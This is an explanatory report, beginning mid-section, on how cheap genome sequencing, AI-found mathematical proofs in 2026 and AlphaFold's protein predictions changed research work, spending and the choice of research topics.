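Discovery clearly sped up for results that come almost directly from sequencing, such as the genes behind inherited diseases. The effect on new drugs came late and is still hard to separate from the effects of changes in regulation and in the diseases that companies work on.

There is no good count of researchers before and after sequencing became cheap. NHGRI funded twelve sequencing centres in 2000 and only three by 2008, as large laboratories with the new machines took over the work. Many more groups began to use sequencing, and they needed people who could analyse the data. Job growth was probably in interpreting the data, though part of it would have come anyway as biology used more computers.

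Scientists took up new kinds of projects more readily than they studied new genes. Whole-genome comparisons between species, tumours and populations became common, but laboratory work on individual genes mostly stayed with those biologists already knew how to study.

NHGRI's spending offers a rare chance to estimate a funder's elasticity of demand. Its sequencing budget rose from $23.3 million in 1996 to $199.3 million in 2002, then fell to $60 million in 2020 (Wetterstrand and LoTempio). At the costs of the time, the 2002 budget would have paid for about three human genomes and the 2020 budget for more than 90,000. If we treat the whole budget as money for genomes, the elasticity is about 0.9, which means NHGRI's demand for sequencing grew almost enough to offset the fall in price, but not enough to keep its spending from falling.

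That estimate starts from the peak of the Human Genome Project, which exaggerates the fall, and it covers only one buyer, NHGRI. Hospitals, other research agencies, biobanks and consumer testing companies began paying for sequencing as the price dropped. Their combined demand was probably more elastic than NHGRI's. Some of the money had previously gone to older methods. Muir and colleagues found that NIH funding linked to genome sequencing rose while funding linked to microarrays, an earlier way of measuring genes, declined.

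## How have computer proofs changed mathematics, from 1976 to 2026?

Computers took over part of the work of checking mathematical proofs in 1976. Programs that could check a whole proof came later, but people still had to find the arguments. In 2026 AI began to find them too, and between May and December it settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### The four colour theorem

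Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Mathematicians tried to prove this for more than a century before Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, succeeded in 1976. Theirs was the first proof of a major theorem to use a computer.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and looked for a contradiction in the smallest such map. They listed small patterns of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each pattern, a computer then showed that the pattern could be replaced with something smaller, the smaller map coloured with four colours, and that colouring extended to the original map. The smallest map needing five colours therefore can't contain any of the patterns, but it has to contain one, so no such map exists.

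The computer took more than 1,000 hours to work through well over 1,000 patterns. People did the rest of the work. The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch had spent years developing the method, and Appel and Haken had to find a list of patterns short enough for the computers of the day. They also had to check by hand that the list was complete, which filled more than 400 pages and which Haken's daughter helped with.

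Many mathematicians were uneasy about the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem because nobody could check the computer's part by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can verify it for themselves. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem, partly because other people repeated the work. In the 1990s, a second team published a proof that used only 633 patterns, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, in which a program checked both the reasoning and the computations.

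### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. He had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a few thousand cases, and a computer ruled these out by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After four years they were 99% certain it was right, but they couldn't check all of the computer calculations. The journal published the written part in 2005.

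Hales wanted to remove the remaining doubt. In January 2003 he announced a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the project's official account. Proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs, accept a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. People have to supply every step, including many that a mathematician would skip as obvious, or write programs that do so.

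Hales and his collaborators therefore had to rewrite the proof before they could formalise it. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes how they fitted the text to the mathematics available in one proof assistant and divided the work among three proof assistants. A conference in Hanoi in 2009 turned Flyspeck into a large international collaboration. The team finished the formal proof in 2014, and the official account has 22 authors.

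Flyspeck confirmed that Hales's proof was correct, but the check took 11 years, and most mathematicians already believed the theorem.

### Lean and its shared library

Flyspeck was difficult partly because the team had to formalise a lot of ordinary mathematics before they could start on sphere packing. In a normal paper, an author can cite a well-known theorem in half a sentence, but someone must formalise that theorem before a formal proof can use it.

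A shared library solves this, because each theorem needs formalising only once. *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (2017), a paper about one such library, suggested that large groups could formalise the undergraduate and graduate curriculum by dividing the work. Users of Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, did this on the largest scale. Volunteers started its library, Mathlib, in 2017.

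Lean won over some leading mathematicians because it helped them with proofs they cared about. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a difficult theorem of his that he wasn't completely sure of. They finished in July 2022. In late 2023 Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, and a group of volunteers formalised a new result in about three weeks. With enough volunteers and a good library of formalised mathematics, formal checking could now be faster than refereeing.

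A library of formalised mathematics can make a new formal proof shorter as well as quicker to write. A formal proof is typically four times as long as the paper it comes from, and ten times is not unusual. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes one that was slightly shorter than its source paper. Earlier contributors had formalised the background theory, and an automatic tool filled in many routine steps.

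### What it costs to formalise a proof

People sometimes use the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to the original's, as a rough measure of the work needed to formalize a proof. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) reports that factors of 3 to 6 are common but that one of its own proofs had a factor of 20 or more, mainly because mathematicians differ so much in how much detail they write down.

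Working time is a more useful measure, though few projects recorded it. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) compares some that did. The last column below assumes a five-day week.

| Theorem and proof assistant | Textbook pages | Time | Working days per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem, Isabelle | 37 | about 12 weeks | 1.6 |
| Prime number theorem, Metamath | 37 | 5 weeks | 0.7 |
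| Dirichlet's theorem, Metamath | 10 | 2 weeks | 1.0 |

The 12 weeks are an estimate, because the people involved worked on and off from 2003. Their own account, *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*, reports that by the end one of them could formalise about a page of the textbook in an eight-hour day. So a page a day is a fair guess for an expert working from a clear textbook.

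Research papers are harder to formalise because they leave out more detail and rely on more recent results. *Formalizing all indexed mathematics as a benchmark for general reasoning* (2026) cites a range of 0.5 to 50 person-months per paper. At $50 an hour, that is about $4,300 to $430,000. Formalising all 4.5 million published papers would take 188,000 to 18.8 million person-years.

The same paper assumes that AI could cut the effort by a factor of 5 to 20, which would lower the cost to between $220 and $87,000 per paper. That assumption, published in June 2026, may already be too cautious, since OpenAI's agents formalised their Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day that September.

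### Why mathematics changed so little before 2026

Nobody seems to have measured how computer proof affected the number of mathematicians or the problems they chose. But most mathematicians went on working much as before, and the resources that computer proof required, described above, help explain why.

A computer that checks cases is useful only after somebody has reduced a problem to a finite list of cases. Appel, Haken and Hales had to do this, and it was the hard part. Most theorems don't break up this way, so for most mathematicians the computer didn't speed up the slow part of proving a theorem.

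Formal proof increased the work needed to establish a result. A mathematician still had to find the argument, and then somebody had to spend weeks or years translating it for a proof assistant. This gave more certainty, but few people thought it was worth the effort, since mathematicians already trusted most refereed proofs. People who could do the translating were also scarce, because they had to understand both the mathematics and the proof assistant. *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* reports that mathematicians also complained of the tedium.

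The demand for mathematicians also depends on much more than how much work it takes to prove a theorem. Universities employ many of them because students need to learn calculus and statistics. Making proofs easier to check gives universities no reason to hire more or fewer lecturers.

### AI begins to find proofs

A tool that finds proofs reduces the main work of mathematics. Jones's model of research bottlenecks implies that fields where research is almost entirely thinking would gain the most from such a tool, and mathematics in 2026 was the first large test of this prediction.

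- In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the first of the year's breakthroughs listed by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, but some arrangements have far more such pairs.
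- In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, with an equation short enough for a tweet, according to Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*.
- On 8 September, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. It was the first solution in 20 years to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.
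- On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture of 1859 limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. As Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day.
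- In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

The December result is about what it means for two spaces to be the same. Topologists call them equivalent if a continuous, reversible map matches every point in one with a point in the other. A stricter test requires the map to be smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. This function matches two lines continuously, but the reverse map has a vertical tangent at zero, so it isn't smooth there. A different map does match the two lines smoothly. The new papers construct spaces that have a continuous match with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but no smooth one.

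A list of successes doesn't give the cost of an average proof. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) point out in *Mathematics of the Future* that we would also need to know how many attempts failed and how much computing and human guidance each one took. They also report that language models can now produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour. Such work is much closer to everyday mathematics than a Navier–Stokes run that would have cost a customer millions of dollars.

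People also contributed more to some of these proofs than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's agents built on earlier human research (Awan, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In these cases AI partly complemented expert mathematicians, though it may soon be able to work without them.

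### From finding proofs to understanding them

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The two formal proofs of the prime number theorem in the table above grew by about 200 and 330 lines a working day. At those speeds, one person would have needed two to three centuries to write 17 million lines. (A person would probably have written a shorter proof.)

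Independent groups verified the code with several checking programs by the next day, so mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A mathematician reading 50 pages every working day would take about 19 years to finish it. Tymoczko's complaint about the four colour theorem applies with far more force here, since Appel and Haken could at least explain how their argument worked.

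Mathematicians have made much faster progress with another result. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, and number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes how mathematicians posted simpler and simpler versions of the proof over the following weeks. Ben Green of Oxford worked out an elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages. Some mathematicians now compete to find the simplest proof rather than the first.

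This is encouraging for human understanding, but it also suggests that explaining proofs may not remain a human job. Green and Barreto both used AI to simplify the argument. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, told Quanta that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, fills in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he is stuck.

Still, AI can't remove all the human time from this step, because the aim is for a person to understand something. Kerr has to do his own learning, however good the explanation is. It isn't yet clear how many people universities and governments will pay to do this learning.

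Mathematicians' attitudes to computer checking have almost reversed since 1976, when people doubted the part of a proof that only a computer had checked. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, instead doubts the part that no computer has checked. Morrison was particularly pleased by the December result because one of OpenAI's two approaches uses tools that Morrison helped to invent, but OpenAI had formalised only the other approach. "So maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison joked, and invited readers to set their own AIs to work on the missing Lean proof.

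### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Brandenberger and colleagues, three mathematicians at MIT, surveyed graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October 2026. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of respondents were graduate students.

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9% of the 266 people who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics said their chance of doing so had fallen over the previous couple of months. It also reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

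These figures show widespread worry, but they don't measure how many people will leave. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to quit. Respondents also weren't asked about the cause, so some answers may reflect other problems with the job market.

Brandenberger et al. also distributed the survey informally, through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and they warn against treating it as rigorous data. People upset about AI may have been more likely to reply. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a survey today might find more pessimism.

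AI tools are already a personal expense for many young mathematicians. Of the 181 who answered a question about how they pay for AI subscriptions, 62% said they paid at least partly out of their own pockets. Only 23% had access through a department or university, and 20% through an adviser or research group. One respondent feared that the job market would become a struggle between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't.

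Another respondent compared giving a professor tokens worth 2,000 with funding a postdoc at 40,000 a year. The tokens are far cheaper, the companies selling them insist they are just as good, and the respondent did not trust administrators to choose well. This is one person's fear, and no university is known to have made that trade. The comparison also leaves out the labour of checking. A professor who replaced a postdoc with tokens would have more to read without anyone to help, and in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment, checking would have cost far more than the subscriptions.

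The written comments suggest that AI has started to change the direction of research. One respondent had lost interest in at least two projects because an AI might solve a well-known conjecture two months into the work. Others had stopped sharing unfinished ideas, or found it harder to justify building a theory step by step when an AI can go straight to the final problem. One had been stuck for weeks because a relevant AI-generated paper was so unclear that its human authors couldn't explain it.

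Some mathematicians had gained a lot. One now spent an hour on a lemma that used to take a few days. Another was working on several projects at once and spending more time on the big picture, but was much more pessimistic about the future and expected AI to take over the big-picture work within a year or two. That fear is reasonable, because a tool that helps a researcher this year can replace them the next.

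### What mathematicians predict

In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) explain that Tao calls the change a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. While proofs were scarce, mathematicians built their journals, prizes, careers and doctoral programmes around rewarding them. But mathematicians always solved problems partly to gain other things, such as insight or new concepts. Tao wants them to pursue those aims directly, by explaining results, exploring related mathematics and building formal libraries together.

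Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, expect a similar shift. They think mathematicians will compete less over who gets credit for a theorem and spend more time choosing questions, interpreting AI's results and repairing errors in the existing literature. They propose that universities judge job candidates by talks, discussions and oral examinations as well as papers.

Etingof and Gerovitch also give several reasons to expect continued demand for mathematicians. The most convincing don't depend on research: students will still want human teachers, universities change slowly, and donors have endowed some posts specifically for mathematics. These could protect existing jobs for years, but they don't give universities a reason to create new ones. Etingof and Gerovitch also argue that society has long paid for pure mathematics because it values the knowledge. That may continue, but until now governments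 could get the knowledge only by paying mathematicians, so they have never had to decide whether to pay for human understanding alone.

*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, argues that society will need expert mathematicians even assuming that AI alone can solve any problem that a person and an AI could solve together. That happened in chess, where human partners soon made the computer's moves worse. If the dialogue is right, society will need mathematicians for something other than helping to find proofs.

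Others doubt that anyone will pay for "proof digestion", or turning machine proofs into shared understanding. One respondent to the survey could not imagine funders supporting it on a large scale, and suspected that tenured professors were deluding themselves about it. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, argues that machines can't end mathematics any more than they could end dancing, because people would still do it. But it adds that pursuing mathematical expertise for a living might become almost impossible.

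*On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) compares what is happening to proof with what happened to calculation, which grew even as the people who calculated for a living lost their occupation. Mathematicians differ from those workers because they also choose problems and teach, so a pure researcher with no students is more at risk of losing their job than a lecturer.

The direction of mathematics could change as well as its size. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts that market forces will eventually absorb pure mathematics into applied work, making mathematics once again inseparable from its uses. Brune and van Erven hope instead that people will decide which questions matter and which results belong in the canon.

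Some mathematicians object to how AI companies are changing mathematics. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration describing a "severe misalignment" between the companies' goals and those of mathematics. They argue that the aim of mathematics is human insight, and that mass-producing AI proofs endangers the culture that produces this insight (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Tao signed the declaration, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

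The declaration is more a judgement about values than a forecast of jobs, so hiring figures alone can't prove it right or wrong. The survey comments about abandoned projects and secrecy support its concern for mathematical culture. Mathematicians also read the machine's Landau–Siegel proof closely and simplified it within weeks, which counts against that concern. The declaration annoyed at least one young mathematician, who told Brandenberger and colleagues that the medallists should have stayed up all night reading the Navier–Stokes proof instead.

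According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign an earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration, because he saw no practical way to slow AI down. But he shares the fear that mathematical culture could collapse, leaving no community of human experts. He imagines future mathematicians as curators who choose from a vast number of AI-generated results and write books about them. He also proposes giving credit to the people who explain such results rather than those who generate them.

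### Hiring and enrolment

There appear to be no published figures yet showing whether AI has reduced university hiring of mathematicians or the number of students choosing mathematics. The survey's figures of 69.9% and 76.3% are expectations, as are the predictions of Tao, Etingof and Gerovitch.

Such figures are unlikely to exist yet. American universities fill most research posts and doctoral places once a year, and most people who started in autumn 2026 had accepted their offers by the spring, before the unit distance result. The first figures that could show an effect are the numbers of posts advertised and doctoral applications received in the winter of 2026–27.

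Mathematicians are already discussing how to hire. Quanta reports that 32 of them met at Harvard and suggested that departments might accept research statements that omit future plans, because research is changing so quickly. This would affect who gets a post more than how many posts there are. One survey respondent asked how a future committee will recognise a good mathematician if an AI can reproduce all of that person's papers.

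When the figures arrive, the mix of jobs will be more informative than the total. Student numbers and government budgets also affect hiring, and could easily hide an effect of AI or look like one, but the competing forecasts differ on which posts are safe. If Etingof and Gerovitch are right about teaching and endowments, permanent lectureships should survive. Research posts without teaching should disappear first if the respondent who compared tokens with postdocs is right, because a professor can most easily replace those with an AI subscription.

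## Did AlphaFold replace laboratory work on protein structures?

In July 2021, Google DeepMind put hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures online for anyone to download. Measuring one structure in a laboratory can cost $100,000 or more. By early 2024, laboratories had not begun to measure fewer proteins, which suggests that predictions were not full substitutes for measurements. Many laboratories were using the predictions to help with their experiments. Economists still disagree about whether AlphaFold changed which proteins laboratories study.

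### How laboratories find a structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that determines what the protein can do and which other molecules can attach to it. For example, HIV needs a protein called HIV-1 protease to copy itself. Scientists first reported this protein's structure in 1989, and chemists then designed drugs that fit into its working part and block it.

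The order of a protein's amino acids is easy to work out, because genes encode it and DNA sequencing is cheap. Finding the folded shape is much harder, and biologists mostly use two methods to do it.

About three-quarters of recent structures come from X-ray crystallography. A team puts a protein's gene into cells that make the protein, purifies it and tries to grow it into a crystal. The team then fires X-rays at the crystal, which scatters them into a pattern. To calculate the protein's shape, the team needs the strength and phase of each scattered wave. The phase is where the wave's peaks fall relative to those of the other waves. The pattern gives the strengths but not the phases, which crystallographers call the phase problem.

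Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) doesn't need a crystal. A team freezes many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and photographs them with an electron microscope. A computer combines hundreds of thousands of pictures showing the protein from different angles into a three-dimensional map. The team then fits the protein's atoms into the map. Cryo-EM works well for large proteins and for those in cell membranes, but the equipment costs millions of dollars.

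Mohnen and Gans (2026) estimate in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that solving a protein structure in the laboratory costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years. Many attempts fail. Even an American programme that specialised in solving structures in bulk obtained them for fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins.

Journals require scientists to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). The archive holds structures for around 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of those known (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

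### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and compares it with related sequences from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines these clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 structures determined by experiment.

Researchers test prediction programs in a contest held every two years, using structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. The main score runs up to 100, and the judges treat 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. Through 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and the second nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind released about 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

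AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 70 usually means the chain's path is reliable at that point, and a score above 90 means the finer details are too.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared about 100 AlphaFold predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). Many predictions matched the data remarkably closely, but about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions.

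AlphaFold also leaves out a protein's surroundings, chemical changes to the protein, and drugs and other molecules that attach to it. Proteins are flexible, but AlphaFold typically predicts only a default shape. A chemist improving a drug needs to see the protein's shape with the drug attached, which an experiment can show. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts proteins together with other molecules, so this gap may narrow.

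### Experiments after July 2021

Hill and Stein counted the structures that laboratories deposited from 2017 to March 2024. After excluding COVID proteins and near-identical structures deposited in batches, they had 61,638. They stopped a year before their data ended because a laboratory can keep a deposit private for up to 12 months.

Laboratories deposited structures at the same rate or slightly faster after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. They averaged about 2,100 a quarter over the whole period. The number of papers reporting these structures also held steady, both overall and in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data that teams had collected after the release, so scientists were not only finishing old projects.

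A shift to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly probably doesn't explain how laboratories kept up their output. AlphaFold's average confidence for the proteins they solved fell by only about one point, which is very small compared with the standard deviation across proteins of more than ten points.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how many structures laboratories would have deposited without AlphaFold. Cryo-EM was spreading and laboratories were recovering from the pandemic, both of which could have increased deposits and hidden some replacement of experiments by AlphaFold. But if AlphaFold had replaced a large share of experiments, the other two changes would have had to offset the loss almost exactly, which seems unlikely.

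Structural biologists say they rarely treat a prediction as a substitute for an experiment. Hill and Stein asked them whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation. Of those who answered, 29% said never, 42% said usually not, and 6% said always or most of the time. These figures come from another version of Hill and Stein's paper, as quoted in *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a professors' group critical of AI companies.

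### A starting model for almost any protein

AlphaFold has helped crystallographers with the phase problem. They usually solve it by molecular replacement, in which a computer works out how a similar protein of known structure would sit in the new crystal and what phases it would produce. The team combines these phases with the measured strengths of the diffracted X-rays to get a rough picture of the new protein, which they then correct.

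Phaser, a program from the 2000s, made molecular replacement easier, but only for proteins with a relative whose structure was already known. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins need to share at least 30% of their amino acid sequence. AlphaFold can supply a starting model for nearly any protein.

Before AlphaFold's release, teams used molecular replacement for just under half of the X-ray structures of proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, presumably by relying on distant relatives that the search program had missed or on unreleased structures. After the release, this share rose by 21 percentage points. For proteins with a close relative, the share was already above 90% and rose by only five to seven points.

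Hill and Stein also tracked the change quarter by quarter. Before AlphaFold, molecular replacement was about 40 percentage points more common for proteins that had a relative above the 30% threshold than for proteins that didn't. The gap began to close only after AlphaFold's release, and by early 2024 it was below ten points. By then, among structures that teams solved by molecular replacement and for which they named a starting model, more than half of those without such a relative started from an AlphaFold model, compared with about 10% of the others. Together, the timing and the named models are convincing evidence that AlphaFold caused the change.

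AlphaFold therefore complements this kind of experiment. But 87% of the structures in Hill and Stein's sample already had a relative similar enough to use as a starting model, so most teams had less to gain. A starting model also doesn't help a team grow a crystal, and bottlenecks like that may be why deposits didn't rise sharply.

Still, the work may have become somewhat faster. According to the blog post, Hill and Stein's survey found that the share of time laboratory researchers spent determining structures had fallen from 47% to 40%. If they worked the same total hours and solved the same number of structures, each structure took about 15% less time. Both assumptions are rough, and the researchers may misremember how they used to spend their time.

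Scientists also seem to use AlphaFold on difficult proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that X-ray structures from papers citing AlphaFold fitted the experimental data less well than other structures, but their data were also less sharp. Among structures with equally sharp data, those from papers citing AlphaFold were as good as the rest.

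### New proteins or familiar ones?

Laboratories could deposit the same number of structures each year and still change which proteins they study. Four studies of AlphaFold report different answers:

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | 61,638 structures, 2017 to early 2024 | Before and after July 2021 | Almost no shift towards badly predicted proteins |
| Mohnen and Gans | 530,495 proteins, 2017 to 2025 | Proteins with better and worse predictions, before and after release | More repeat work on known proteins, no rise in first structures |
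| Sun and colleagues | 245,396 structures | Work on novel proteins against its earlier trend | A long decline in novelty halted |
| Qian | Experimental structures | Very well predicted proteins and others of a similar kind | A move away from very well predicted proteins |

Mohnen and Gans measured each protein's coverage, the share of its amino acids that AlphaFold places with a confidence of at least 70. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how deposits changed for proteins with high and low coverage. They adjusted for features such as length, how much scientists had already studied the protein, and whether it sits in a membrane.

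Deposits rose by 41% for a protein with full coverage, relative to one with none. Among proteins that already had a structure before 2017, follow-up deposits rose by 64%. Few proteins have coverage near zero, so it is more realistic to compare typical proteins in the top and bottom quarters by coverage. That comparison gives increases of 14% in all deposits and 21% in follow-ups.

The 41% increase compares deposits for well-covered proteins with deposits for other proteins, so it can be true even though Hill and Stein found no surge in deposits. For example, if laboratories went from depositing 100 structures a year for each group to 117 for well-covered proteins and 83 for the others, the first group would have gained 41% relative to the second, but the total would still be 200.

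First structures didn't increase for well-covered proteins. In Mohnen and Gans's main estimate, an unsolved protein's chance of getting its first structure, already only about 0.2% a year, fell by 31%. They treat this estimate cautiously. They also found a fall when they repeated the test with a pretend release date of 2016, so part of the decline began before AlphaFold. The first structures that laboratories did deposit tended to be closer to proteins they had already solved.

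The content of the deposits also changed. Compared with proteins with no coverage, fully covered proteins had 41% more deposits showing a new shape of a known protein and 22% more showing a protein with a biologically relevant molecule attached. Deposits that were the first in a family of similar proteins fell by 49%, and deposits showing a fold new to the archive fell by 62%.

Mohnen and Gans explain this by saying that AlphaFold substitutes for some experiments and complements others. If AlphaFold has predicted a protein's basic shape, an experiment that would find only that shape is worth less. But an experiment to see how the protein binds a drug becomes easier, because the team can start from the prediction.

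Sun and colleagues grouped proteins across the whole archive that share at least 70% of their sequence. They called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures in an average project fell by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold, then stopped falling. By late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend.

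The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts well and papers that cite AlphaFold. Papers that cited it also studied 38% more novel proteins than other papers from the same period. That comparison doesn't prove much by itself, because teams studying unfamiliar proteins most need a predicted model and so have the most reason to cite AlphaFold. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* reports that AlphaFold users are also more likely to submit structures unlike known ones, but the same problem applies.

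But Sun and colleagues have a partial answer. If AlphaFold had only attracted citations from projects that would have happened anyway, the papers that didn't cite it should have become less novel at a faster rate, because many of the most novel projects had moved into the group that did. They found no such change. The decline might still have levelled off without AlphaFold, since a share can't fall at a constant rate forever.

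### Which findings conflict?

Hill and Stein's nearly constant average confidence could hide two opposite changes, one due to cryo-EM and the other to AlphaFold. In Mohnen and Gans's raw figures, deposits rose most for proteins with the *lowest* coverage. They attribute this largely to cryo-EM, which made it easier to study the large proteins and membrane proteins that AlphaFold predicts less well. After adjusting for these features, they find that deposits rose more for well-covered proteins, which is why their result differs from Hill and Stein's.

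Qian (2026), as summarised by Hill and Stein, compared proteins within narrow classes and found that structural biologists moved away from those AlphaFold predicted with an average confidence above 90, especially if few other scientists needed the structure. Mohnen and Gans's main measure doesn't distinguish these proteins from moderately well predicted ones, because it counts an amino acid as covered whether its score is 75 or 95. Both results would hold if experiments increase once a prediction is good enough to use as a starting model, then decrease once it leaves little to find.

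That may not fully reconcile them, since Mohnen and Gans report the same pattern with other confidence cut-offs. The experimental method also matters. Qian found the decline in X-ray work. Mohnen and Gans found a clear relative increase of 68% for cryo-EM, but their 34% increase for X-ray structures was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Sun and colleagues' result is partly compatible with fewer new folds, because they define novelty more loosely than Mohnen and Gans do. A protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one can count as novel in their study. Mohnen and Gans group proteins at a 50% threshold, so they would usually place it in a family that already has a structure. Its fold would almost certainly be familiar too, since proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence nearly always have the same fold.

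But the two studies do conflict over well-predicted proteins. Sun and colleagues find that novelty recovered mainly among these proteins. Mohnen and Gans find that it was among these proteins that follow-up work rose and first structures did not, which should have made novelty fall faster. The studies' different definitions and samples might explain the conflict, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Mohnen and Gans, for example, include only proteins catalogued before 2017.

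The increase in follow-up work that Mohnen and Gans found is the best supported of these findings about direction, because they compared proteins with each other and found no such increase when they repeated the analysis with a false release date. The evidence on first structures is weaker on both sides, because the decline Mohnen and Gans found had partly begun before AlphaFold, and Sun and colleagues rely mainly on a break in a trend, without a comparison group.

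Earlier software gives reason to expect that a new tool could change the direction of research. According to Mohnen and Gans, Soomi Kim (2025) studied the release of Phaser by comparing proteins for which molecular replacement was usable with proteins for which it wasn't. Sun and colleagues cite this work when they describe molecular replacement as a tool that reinforces existing knowledge, because it helps most with proteins related to ones whose structures scientists have already solved. They think AlphaFold instead helps most where scientists know least.

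Hill and Stein's results support Sun and colleagues on the experiment itself. Scientists had used molecular replacement more for proteins with a relative whose structure was already solved, and AlphaFold removed most of that gap. But scientists still need a reason to study an unfamiliar protein, and the money to try. Mohnen and Gans's results suggest that researchers were still drawn to well-known proteins even when every protein had a predicted structure.

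### Training data for later systems

The proteins that researchers choose to study in the laboratory also affect future AI, because experimental structures are training data. More structures of proteins with drugs attached should help systems such as AlphaFold 3. Fewer new folds could leave later systems with less training data from outside the areas biologists already know well.

Mohnen and Gans point out that a laboratory has little reason to consider how useful its structures will be to the developers of later AI. Suppose a follow-up structure is worth 10 to the laboratory and 2 to those developers, while a first structure of an unfamiliar protein is worth 8 to the laboratory and 6 to the developers. The unfamiliar protein's structure is worth more in total, 14 against 12, but the laboratory will choose the follow-up unless somebody pays it for the benefit to others.

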